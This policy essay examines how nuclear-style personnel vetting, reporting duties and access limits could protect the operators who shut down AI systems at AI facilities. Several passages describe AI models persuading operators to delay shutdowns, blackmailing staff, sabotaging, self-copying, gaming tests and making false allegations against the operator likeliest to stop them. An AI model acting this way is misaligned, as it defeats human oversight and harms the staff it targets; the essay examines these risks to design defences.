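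*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most federal insider-threat programs for defining an insider as a person, even though AI models now work on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test the models for harmful behavior, monitor them continuously and decide in advance when a model should lose its access. An AI facility would need to do the same with any system that advises its operators.

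### The argument over foreign staff

Vetting AI staff became a political issue in June 2026, mainly because of fears about foreign nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone and cut off its foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

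The legal basis was an old rule that showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Chip makers and defense contractors have long handled this with "technology control plans", which set out who may see what and include personnel screening. Just Security argues that AI companies should do the same and match the depth of vetting to the job. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and be screened against government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation.

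Some governments pressure or recruit their citizens abroad, which is the case for excluding foreigners altogether. Investigators also have good reason to ask about foreign ties because some recent American spies had divided loyalties. But about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a CSET estimate that Just Security cites, so foreign ties do little to identify which researchers might be threats. A ban would also send many of those researchers to competitors, including China.

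This debate is about information leaving the country and has little to do with whether a technician would sabotage the facility, for example by opening a breaker. Nuclear plants admit foreign nationals who pass the usual checks, and AI facilities have no obvious reason to be stricter about who maintains their cooling systems.

### What a private employer may check

An AI company that tried to copy the nuclear rules would face legal obstacles. The NRC can require vetting because nobody may run a reactor without its license, and Congress has given plants powers that most employers lack. Since 1986, the Atomic Energy Act has required plants to fingerprint people seeking unescorted access, and the FBI returns their records through the NRC. Private employers generally cannot order an FBI check unless a federal law or an approved state law allows it, so they usually hire a commercial firm to search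 court records.

**Criminal and credit records.** The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets employers buy background and credit reports on applicants if they notify them in writing, get their permission, and give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. California law, which applies where many AI companies have their headquarters, also generally bars commercial investigators from reporting convictions more than seven years old and lets employers check credit only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. The trade-secret exception probably covers an AI researcher, but perhaps not a cleaner who works next to the circuit breakers.

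California also gives applicants the right to a copy of any investigative report on them. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage. He said this right can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't safely show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. The problem is real but may be easier to solve than it sounds, since nuclear plants have a similar duty but are allowed to withhold who supplied the information. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but an applicant rejected by mistake would have little information with which to challenge the decision.

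**Psychological and medical tests.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job. After an offer, it may require one if it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job. Psychological tests that look for mental disorders, including the one nuclear plants use, count as medical examinations. For existing staff, the employer has to show that an examination is related to the job and necessary for the business. A company might be able to justify reassessing its mandated operators every five years, but it would have to be ready to defend this in court.

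**Drug tests.** The Americans with Disabilities Act treats a test for alcohol as a medical examination, but not a test for illegal drugs. State law can be stricter. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing people because a test found inactive traces of cannabis, the drug that nuclear plants detect most often.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. It exempts some security firms that guard places such as power plants, and it allows the government to test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors. AI companies lose little from the ban because polygraphs perform badly in screening.

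**Discrimination.** Employers may not reject people because of their race, religion or national origin. They also generally may not prefer citizens over permanent residents or refugees, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that stopped hiring operators born in China would probably be breaking the law, even if its motive was security.

A federal requirement would remove many of these obstacles. An employer accused of violating the Americans with Disabilities Act can defend itself by showing that another federal rule required the examination. California relaxes several of its limits when a law or regulator requires the check. A voluntary program therefore exposes a company to lawsuits that a mandatory one would largely prevent, so even a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to support a requirement.

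### The electric grid's lighter rule

The electric grid has a much lighter requirement. CIP-004 is a personnel standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that federal regulators oversee. It covers people, including contractors, who have electronic or unescorted physical access to the grid's more important control systems.

The company must confirm each person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, covering everywhere they lived for six months or more. It sets its own criteria for judging the results and repeats the check at least every seven years. The standard requires no credit check, psychological assessment, drug test or behavioral observation, so an operator with large gambling debts and no convictions would pass.

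CIP-004 is stricter about managing access. Staff take security training at least every 15 months, and each quarter the company confirms that everyone with access is authorized to have it. When someone leaves, the company has 24 hours to revoke their unescorted physical access and their remote access. These steps cost little and raise few privacy problems, and an AI company could adopt them without waiting for Congress.

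CIP-004 generally does not cover data centers, because they buy power and do not run the grid. The way the rule was made may be a more useful model for AI facilities than its contents. The power industry writes the standards, but they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. A similar arrangement for AI facilities would use AI companies' technical knowledge without letting them opt out.

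### Routes to a requirement

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) rated four approaches to making AI companies improve their security. They first interviewed experts and studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Approach | What pushes a company to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
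|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law | Inspections, penalties, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to the government | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Loss of certification, bad publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | Low | Low | Low |

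These ratings are judgments, and nobody has tried any of the first three options on AI companies in this form. The ratings seem about right for preventing theft, but the differences between them are probably larger for mandated operators. A company that lost its federal contracts could still run its AI system for everyone else. An industry body would depend on the goodwill of executives, who may be the people putting pressure on the operators. The partnerships in the June memorandum belong in the bottom row, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies access to government vetting programs as part of that approach.

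The government can also require some screening through export law. When a company applies for a license to let a foreign employee work with controlled technology, the Commerce Department can attach conditions, including a control plan with personnel screening. These conditions cover only foreign staff who work with controlled technology, so they would miss an American technician with a key to the switchgear.

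Congress would have to pass a law to create mandated operators. The same law could open FBI records, settle the conflicts with employment rules and give an agency power to inspect, so it would be odd to require operators but leave their vetting voluntary. The hard part would be building an agency that could do the job. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes work less well when they lack expertise and resources, and their proposed regulator would start from nothing inside the Commerce Department. Their model also protects whistleblowers, which would matter to an operator who needed to report a boss.

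If Congress did not want a full licensing system, it could pass a narrower law letting AI facilities request FBI checks for a short list of jobs. That would close the most obvious gap at fairly low cost, though no one would inspect the results.

### Which jobs to cover

The nuclear critical group is a good starting point for such a list because membership depends on what people could do rather than on their rank.

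| Nuclear job | Nearest match at an AI facility | What a corrupt person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator | Mandated operator | Refuse or delay a shutdown |
| Non-licensed operator | Technician for power, cooling or servers | Disable a switch or restart equipment |
| Administrator of digital systems | Administrator of building controls, networks or shutdown software | Make a shutdown fail from another city |
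| Armed guard or alarm station operator | Guard or alarm monitor | Keep a shutdown crew out |
| Security instructor | Trainer who teaches the shutdown procedure | Teach a step that does not work |
| Reviewing official | Anyone who grants access or manages vetting records | Let in several other people |
| No close match | Engineer who controls the AI system that advises operators | Change the advice that every operator receives |
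| No close match | Executive who can overrule, promote or fire operators | Put pressure on all of them at once |

Remote administrators belong on the list even if they never visit the site, as they do under the nuclear rules. The last two rows of the table go beyond the nuclear model. A reactor has no equivalent of an AI model that advises people, where an engineer can change the advice it gives overnight. Plant executives can put pressure on operators, but the nuclear rules do not put them in the critical group just for being in charge. An AI facility should probably include its executives, but a company's own reviewing official would find it difficult to deny access to the chief executive, so an outside agency would have to make that decision.

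Some of the people AI companies now watch most closely would not need to be on this list. A researcher who can copy model weights is a serious theft risk but may have no way to affect the power supply. Companies worried about theft would still want to vet that researcher thoroughly, so a facility might have two lists that only partly overlap.

Contractors who visit briefly, such as generator mechanics or a chip maker's repair staff, are harder to vet because full vetting could take longer than the repair. The usual solution is to escort them, though the escort would have to understand the work.

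Someone also has to be responsible for the whole list. At a nuclear plant, the licensee answers to the NRC for everyone inside. An AI developer may rent its computers from a cloud company, which may in turn lease the building from a third company that employs the electricians. Each company could reasonably assume that another had vetted a person with access.

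## Which nuclear measures would work against AI influence, and at what cost?

AI facilities could copy at least eight measures from nuclear plants. The table rates how much each would probably help against attempts to bribe, coerce or persuade mandated operators. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried the measures for this purpose. Even reactors have no standard way to measure how well an insider-threat program works, according to *Crafting a Self-Assessment Framework for Ongoing Evaluation of Insider Threat Mitigation Programs* (Noonan and Dunning, 2025).

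| Measure | Bribery | Coercion | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Some | Some | Little |
| Credit check | Some | Little | None |
| Psychological assessment | Little | Little | Little |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Little | Little | None |
| Behavioral observation | Little | Some | Little |
| Self-reporting | Some | Some | Little |
| Limited access | Much | Much | Some |
| Two-person rule | Much | Some | Little |

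Background checks catch some applicants who have stolen before or lied about their past, and these people may be more willing than most to take a bribe. The checks also weaken blackmail, because nobody can threaten to reveal a conviction that the employer already knows about. They don't protect against a threat to an operator's child. They might reveal an applicant who already campaigns against shutting AI systems down, but an AI system would do most of its persuading after the operator started work.

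Credit checks find debts, which make a bribe more tempting. They help less against coercion, because lenders who threaten borrowers don't usually report to credit bureaus. They don't help identify someone who sincerely believes in an AI system, since that belief doesn't affect a credit report.

Psychological tests look mainly for disorders, which most corruptible people don't have. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk of harmful insider behavior, so testing for them helps little in judging one applicant. Drug tests remove a few people who owe money to a dealer or have a habit to hide, but they don't reveal what people believe.

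Behavioral observation should work better on coercion than on bribery, because fear is harder to hide than money. It has some value against persuasion, since some people who have been persuaded talk about their views, as Blake Lemoine did at Google. Self-reporting should work against threats and unwanted offers, because most people who receive them probably want the problem to go away and would report it if it were safe to speak up. It is unlikely to work when an AI system has persuaded an operator, because that operator sees no problem to report.

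Limiting access works whatever the insider's motive. After the Coinbase breach, Kane Narraway, who runs security for the software company Canva, pointed out that a company can do everything right and someone can still pay its insiders. He advised limiting staff's standing access, in comments quoted by The Stack.

This helps much less if one persuader is corrupting the staff than if people turn independently. Suppose the imaginary site cut the number of people who could each cause a disaster alone from 200 to 20. If people turn independently, the chance that at least one turns falls from 87 percent to 18 percent. If one persuader is responsible, it falls only from 10 percent to about 9 percent, because an argument that works on one person in ten will probably work on at least one of 20. The site would have to cut the number to five to bring that chance down to 4 percent.

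A two-person rule forces a briber to recruit two people, either of whom might report the approach. Threatening two families at once is also harder than threatening one, though the gang in Northern Ireland did it. The rule is weakest against a persuader who talks to both people every day.

### Debts, secrets and sincere beliefs

The nuclear model works best against corruption that has a cause or leaves a trace investigators can find, such as a debt, unexplained wealth or a secret that invites blackmail. It is least suited to cases where an AI persuades an honest person, who at first has nothing to hide, passes every test and may be the most conscientious operator on the shift.

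Terry Childs, one of Pistillo and colleagues' examples of human insiders, was a network engineer for the city of San Francisco. In 2008 he refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's network. Nobody had bribed him, but he apparently thought his superiors weren't competent to have the passwords, and he went to jail before giving them to the mayor. An operator who decided that a shutdown order was a mistake could reason in much the same way.

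A facility could give such an operator less discretion. Its rules might require operators to carry out a verified shutdown order within ten minutes and take any objection to an outside official afterward. An AI system would then have to persuade the operator to break a plain rule, which is harder than persuading someone to interpret a vague one generously. But the rule would also bind an operator who had a good reason to hesitate, for example because a hospital depended on the system. The facility would have to find most of these exceptions and write them down in advance.

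### Would repeat credit checks find a bribe?

The NRC proposes to keep the credit check for new applicants but drop the repeat checks. Dropping them would hinder the detection of bribes less than it seems, because a credit report covers loans, late payments and bankruptcies, but not savings or income. An operator who used a bribe to pay off credit cards would improve their report.

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. He told colleagues that his wife's family had money. Credit checks are poorly suited to catching someone who pays in cash. Ames's bank records exposed him, but the CIA took years to examine them properly.

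Repeat checks are better at finding people who have become easier to bribe. The NRC would rely on arrest records and colleagues instead, but being in debt isn't a crime, and people often hide debts even from their families.

The government has moved in the opposite direction with its own staff. It used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, and it is replacing those reinvestigations with continuous automated checks that cover financial records as well as arrests. The NRC, by contrast, wants plants to use FBI notices that cover only criminal activity.

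The NRC could still be right about reactors, where few people have much to gain by bribing an operator. At an AI facility, a delayed shutdown might be worth billions of dollars to someone. A credit report costs little compared with an operator's salary, so a facility should probably keep checking the credit of people who can block a shutdown, even if it stops checking everyone else's.

### Reporting an approach

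The nuclear self-reporting duty covers arrests, charges and court appearances. It doesn't specifically cover bribe offers or threats, which would matter more at an AI facility. Most of the additions below are inferences from other fields, because nobody appears to have proposed them for mandated operators.

An employee's report can stop a bribery plot, as it did at Tesla in 2020. That summer, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to plant malware in the company's network, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Nevada Company's Computer Network*. Fortune (2020) reported that Kriuchkov had met the employee years earlier, got back in touch on WhatsApp and traveled to Nevada to see him. The plotters hoped to extort $4 million, so they were willing to spend a quarter of it on one insider.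 The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department.

This went much better than the attempted recruitment at Dresden. Neither case shows how often people report offers, and accepted offers rarely become public. But a facility can make reporting more likely by asking staff to report offers. Since 2017, a federal directive has required people with clearances to report attempts to blackmail, coerce or entice them into giving up classified information.

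An AI facility would have to define an approach more carefully, because its operators might talk to an AI system on every shift. A workable rule could require them to report any occasion when the system:

- suggested delaying or skipping a step in a shutdown;
- asked them to keep a conversation private;
- offered them something of value;
- asked about their money, their family or a colleague's loyalties.

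Operators could follow this rule without deciding whether the AI system meant harm. The rule would also make a system more likely to be reported the more operators it tried to persuade. If it tried the same approach on ten operators, and each had a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 97 percent. This assumes that the operators decide independently and that the approach doesn't work on those who would otherwise have reported it.

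### Financial disclosure and help under threat

Financial disclosure would cover what credit checks miss. Operators would list their income, savings, property and large gifts, and an investigator would compare the list with how they live. The same federal directive requires people with top-secret access to report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

Research suggests that financial disclosure by itself does little to reduce corruption. Simeon Djankov and colleagues (2010) compared disclosure rules for politicians in 175 countries and found less corruption where the public could see the disclosures, but not where politicians disclosed only to parliament. An AI facility could hardly publish its operators' finances, since this would show bribers whom to approach.

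Audits look more promising. In an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, Benjamin Olken (2007) raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 percent to 100 percent, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. Inviting villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average, which is discouraging for programs that rely on colleagues to monitor each other. The audit result may not carry over, because padding the bill for a road is much more common than betraying an employer. Still, a facility could cheaply audit a few operators' forms at random each year, though it would struggle to find payments in digital currency, which Kriuchkov offered to use.

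People under threat need help more than monitoring. For mandated operators, the reporting channels and protection that Nevo suggested could include a 24-hour telephone line outside the company, answered by someone with authority to take the caller off duty on full pay and send police to the family. Operators should be able to call without first telling a supervisor what the blackmailer knows. The facility could promise not to fire anyone over the secret itself, but complete immunity would go too far, because an operator who had already sabotaged a switch could use it to escape punishment.

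### Which AI systems should operators use?

A facility could forbid its operators to take advice from the AI system they might have to shut down. They could instead use a model from another developer that ran at a different site, kept no memory of personal conversations and stored a record that an outsider could read. The ban would probably be the most direct protection against persuasion, and it would also stop the system from learning who was lonely, angry or short of money.

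The facility's own model might know the cooling equipment better than any outside model, so operators would lose some useful help. The protection would also be incomplete. Other people at the site would still use the facility's model and could pass on its arguments, and an operator might talk to its consumer version for hours at home. An employer could ask operators to avoid this, but enforcing the rule would mean inspecting their private phones, and many good candidates would refuse the job.

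### Practicing on the staff

Nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks. The June proposal would require each guard to take part in a full-scale exercise every three years instead of every year, though each plant would still hold at least one a year. An AI facility could also stage attempts to corrupt its operators, such as having a stranger offer them consulting work or sending them a forged message postponing a shutdown. After its 2025 breach, Coinbase said it was spending more on simulating similar threats to find weak points. Police departments have long staged bribes to test their officers.

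Training against deceptive email, which suggests what to expect from exercises against AI influence, barely reduced failures in the California hospital study. Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) at ETH Zurich studied about 14,000 employees at another organization for 15 months and found that the usual training after a failed test didn't make people more resistant and may have made them less so. But employees' reports allowed the organization to spot new attacks quickly. This suggests that exercises should mainly train staff to report attempts, because a report can protect everyone, not only the post of the operator who resists.

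Exercises would also give managers an estimate of how often operators fail, though not a very reassuring one. If a facility tested all 60 operators once and every one passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Staff may resent the deception, especially if a test uses a sick relative or a fake friendship. But operators who knew that any strange offer might be a test would have a selfish reason to report a real one.

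The facility should probably use fixed scripts and human actors for most of this. Training an AI model to find the arguments that work on its own operators would create the threat the facility is trying to guard against.

### Using AI to watch the staff

An AI system can read door logs, camera footage and messages all day without getting tired, so managers may want to use one for behavioral observation. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews such tools for nuclear sites and identifies possible uses in six areas, from checking identity documents to tracking nuclear material. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a U.S. government research center, published the report in May 2026.

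But they rule out using AI to predict who will become an insider. There are too few known cases to train or test such a system, and a false accusation can end a career. They call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle for tools that score a person's trustworthiness. A tool that searches for a particular record, such as an undisclosed conviction, is much easier to check because the record either exists or it doesn't.

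Even a highly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when betrayal is rare. Baweja and colleagues mention an algorithm that detected signs of misuse in a simulated research reactor with 99 percent accuracy. At a company of 10,000, a tool that was right about 99 percent of people would flag about 100 loyal employees along with the five betrayers. The errors may also fall unevenly, since a system that learns what is "normal" can flag people from other cultures or people with autism. Pluff and Nair (2023), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, ask what happens when tools meant to protect people work against them.

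At an AI facility, the tool that assesses operators' fitness for duty might be the same AI system they are there to control. It would then hold a list of their weaknesses and have influence over who kept their jobs. Baweja and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a tool for detecting drunkenness or fatigue to make a false allegation. An AI system could make such an allegation against the operator most likely to shut it down.

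One recommendation is to confirm every sign of impairment by a different method before acting. This protects people from false accusations, but it doesn't reveal anyone the AI monitoring tool deliberately leaves unflagged. The agency that investigates people for federal clearances says it keeps a human involved when it uses AI to look for insider threats, according to MeriTalk. A human who sees only the flagged names can't tell who is missing, so reviewers should also examine some unflagged staff at random. The monitoring tool should come from a different developer than the facility's main AI system, which should have no access to the tool's files.

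### Treating the AI system as an insider

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays an organization's trust in a way that could cause harm. They argue that an AI system can fit this definition as well as a person can, because it has legitimate access to valuable things, may turn harmful before or after an organization starts using it, and may come under an outsider's influence. They also warn that an AI system could help a human insider avoid detection, or persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming it needs this to do its job.

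Many personnel checks have a rough equivalent for AI. Martin and Mercer compare the document that describes a model's purpose and test results to a résumé, and the model's training data to a job applicant's associates. They suggest that a public body could keep a record of models' past wrongdoing. After deployment, models from different vendors could check one another's work, as colleagues do. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on using different vendors. Two copies of one model would share nearly all of its faults, so pairing them would provide little of the independent checking that the two-person rule is meant to ensure.

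Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, go further and call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They list behavior that researchers have seen from models in tests, including sabotage, blackmail, secretly gaining extra access and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that such tests don't necessarily predict what models will do in ordinary use. They also propose deciding in advance what would justify removing a model's access. This would be especially useful at an AI facility, because staff wouldn't have to make that decision during an emergency, when they might be relying on the model for help.

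An AI system differs from a human insider in that it has no debts or family, and the threat of prison may not deter it. It is also easier to examine in some respects. A company can put a model through 10,000 simulated emergencies before giving it access, which it could never do with a human operator. The results are only partly reliable, because a model may recognize a test, but the company still learns far more from them than any employer knows about how an employee would respond to a bribe.

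Restricting the AI system could also achieve more than further staff vetting. At the hypothetical site with one persuader, cutting the number of dangerous posts barely helped. Halving the chance that the persuader found a working approach, perhaps by keeping it away from the operators, would halve the risk to 5 percent without changing any posts. Martin and Mercer say the evidence about insider risk is weak for both humans and AI, so a facility shouldn't rely entirely on restricting either.

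### False positives and lost talent

Vetting will turn away some good people. The Tesla employee who reported the $1 million offer was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record, according to Fortune. If Tesla had refused to hire people born in Russia, it would have turned away the person who protected it. Kriuchkov, who made the offer, presumably approached him partly because of his Russian background, so that background made him a more likely target, but it didn't make him more likely to betray the company.

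Employers can reduce the harm by reassigning people they have doubts about instead of firing them. Most jobs at an AI company don't involve control over a shutdown. If a check wrongly flagged three of 60 operators, the company could give them other work at the same pay while it investigated. This would be harder for a small contractor with no other work for an electrician, and rumors might still hurt a flagged worker.

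### Privacy and the vetting files

Operators would give up a good deal of privacy. Their employer could learn about their debts, drinking and mental health, and who had threatened them. People accept this at nuclear plants, but at an AI facility, an AI system might use the information for blackmail. In Anthropic's simulations, models did this with information from company email.

Vetting files would be even more useful to a blackmailer. In 2015 the U.S. government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Any AI facility that collected such files would have to protect them as carefully as its shutdown switch. It should collect only information relevant to the job, delete it when the operator leaves and keep it off every network that its AI systems can reach. It may be safest for an outside agency to hold the files and send the facility only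 a decision, though this would make mistakes harder for the operator to challenge.

### What it would cost

Checks cost much less than extra staff. If a thorough investigation cost $6,000 and a facility repeated it every three years for 60 operators, it would spend $120,000 a year. A two-person rule that added one post around the clock would require about five more people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take vacations. At $200,000 each, including benefits, they would cost $1 million a year.

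The NRC estimates that its whole June package would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, or roughly half a million dollars per operating reactor. The package covers guards, drug testing and much else besides vetting. A company that spends billions of dollars on one AI site could afford costs of this size. Delay might be a bigger problem, because a clearance investigation can take many months. The nuclear process is usually much quicker, and a company could start vetting operators while it was still building the site.

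### Staff who raise safety concerns

A system for finding disloyal staff can also be used to find those who report dangers. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories about the company into a special version of ChatGPT that can search employees' messages and identify who may have had access to the leaked information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers*. It isn't clear whether this has caught anyone, and companies have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks. But an operator who wanted to warn a journalist or regulator that a model was dangerous would have reason to fear the same search.

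Probably the most serious objection to copying the nuclear model is that managers could use vetting to remove operators who raise safety concerns. A manager could describe an operator who keeps saying that a system should be shut down as unstable or disruptive, even though the law is meant to keep such people at the breakers. Nuclear rules forbid plants to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and workers can take their concerns directly to the NRC. An AI facility would need the same protection and an outside body to hear appeals. If the facility removed an operator soon after a safety complaint, the outside body should review the case automatically.

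Staff should also be free to say that AI systems deserve moral consideration, or that a particular shutdown was wrong. If a company punished these opinions, staff who sincerely held them would learn to hide them.

### Operators who answer to the company

An honest, well-vetted operator may still be loyal to an employer that wants to ignore a shutdown order. The company pays the operator's salary, decides on promotions and may have given the operator shares. Ordinary vetting doesn't address this because it treats loyalty to the company as a good sign.

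An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) suggests that who pays auditors can affect how honestly they report. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported figures just under the legal limit. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change in pay alone contributed.

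A law could likewise require companies to pay into a fund that employs the mandated operators and assigns them to facilities. The operators' pay would then not depend on the company whose system they might have to stop. But they would know less about the site at first, and the company would have less reason to train them well.

Public employees can face pressure too, since the government might depend on the AI system for military work, or a head of state might want it for an unlawful purpose. One remedy would be to put a company operator and an outside operator on every shift and let either one shut the system down alone. Anyone who wanted to keep it running would then have to influence both.
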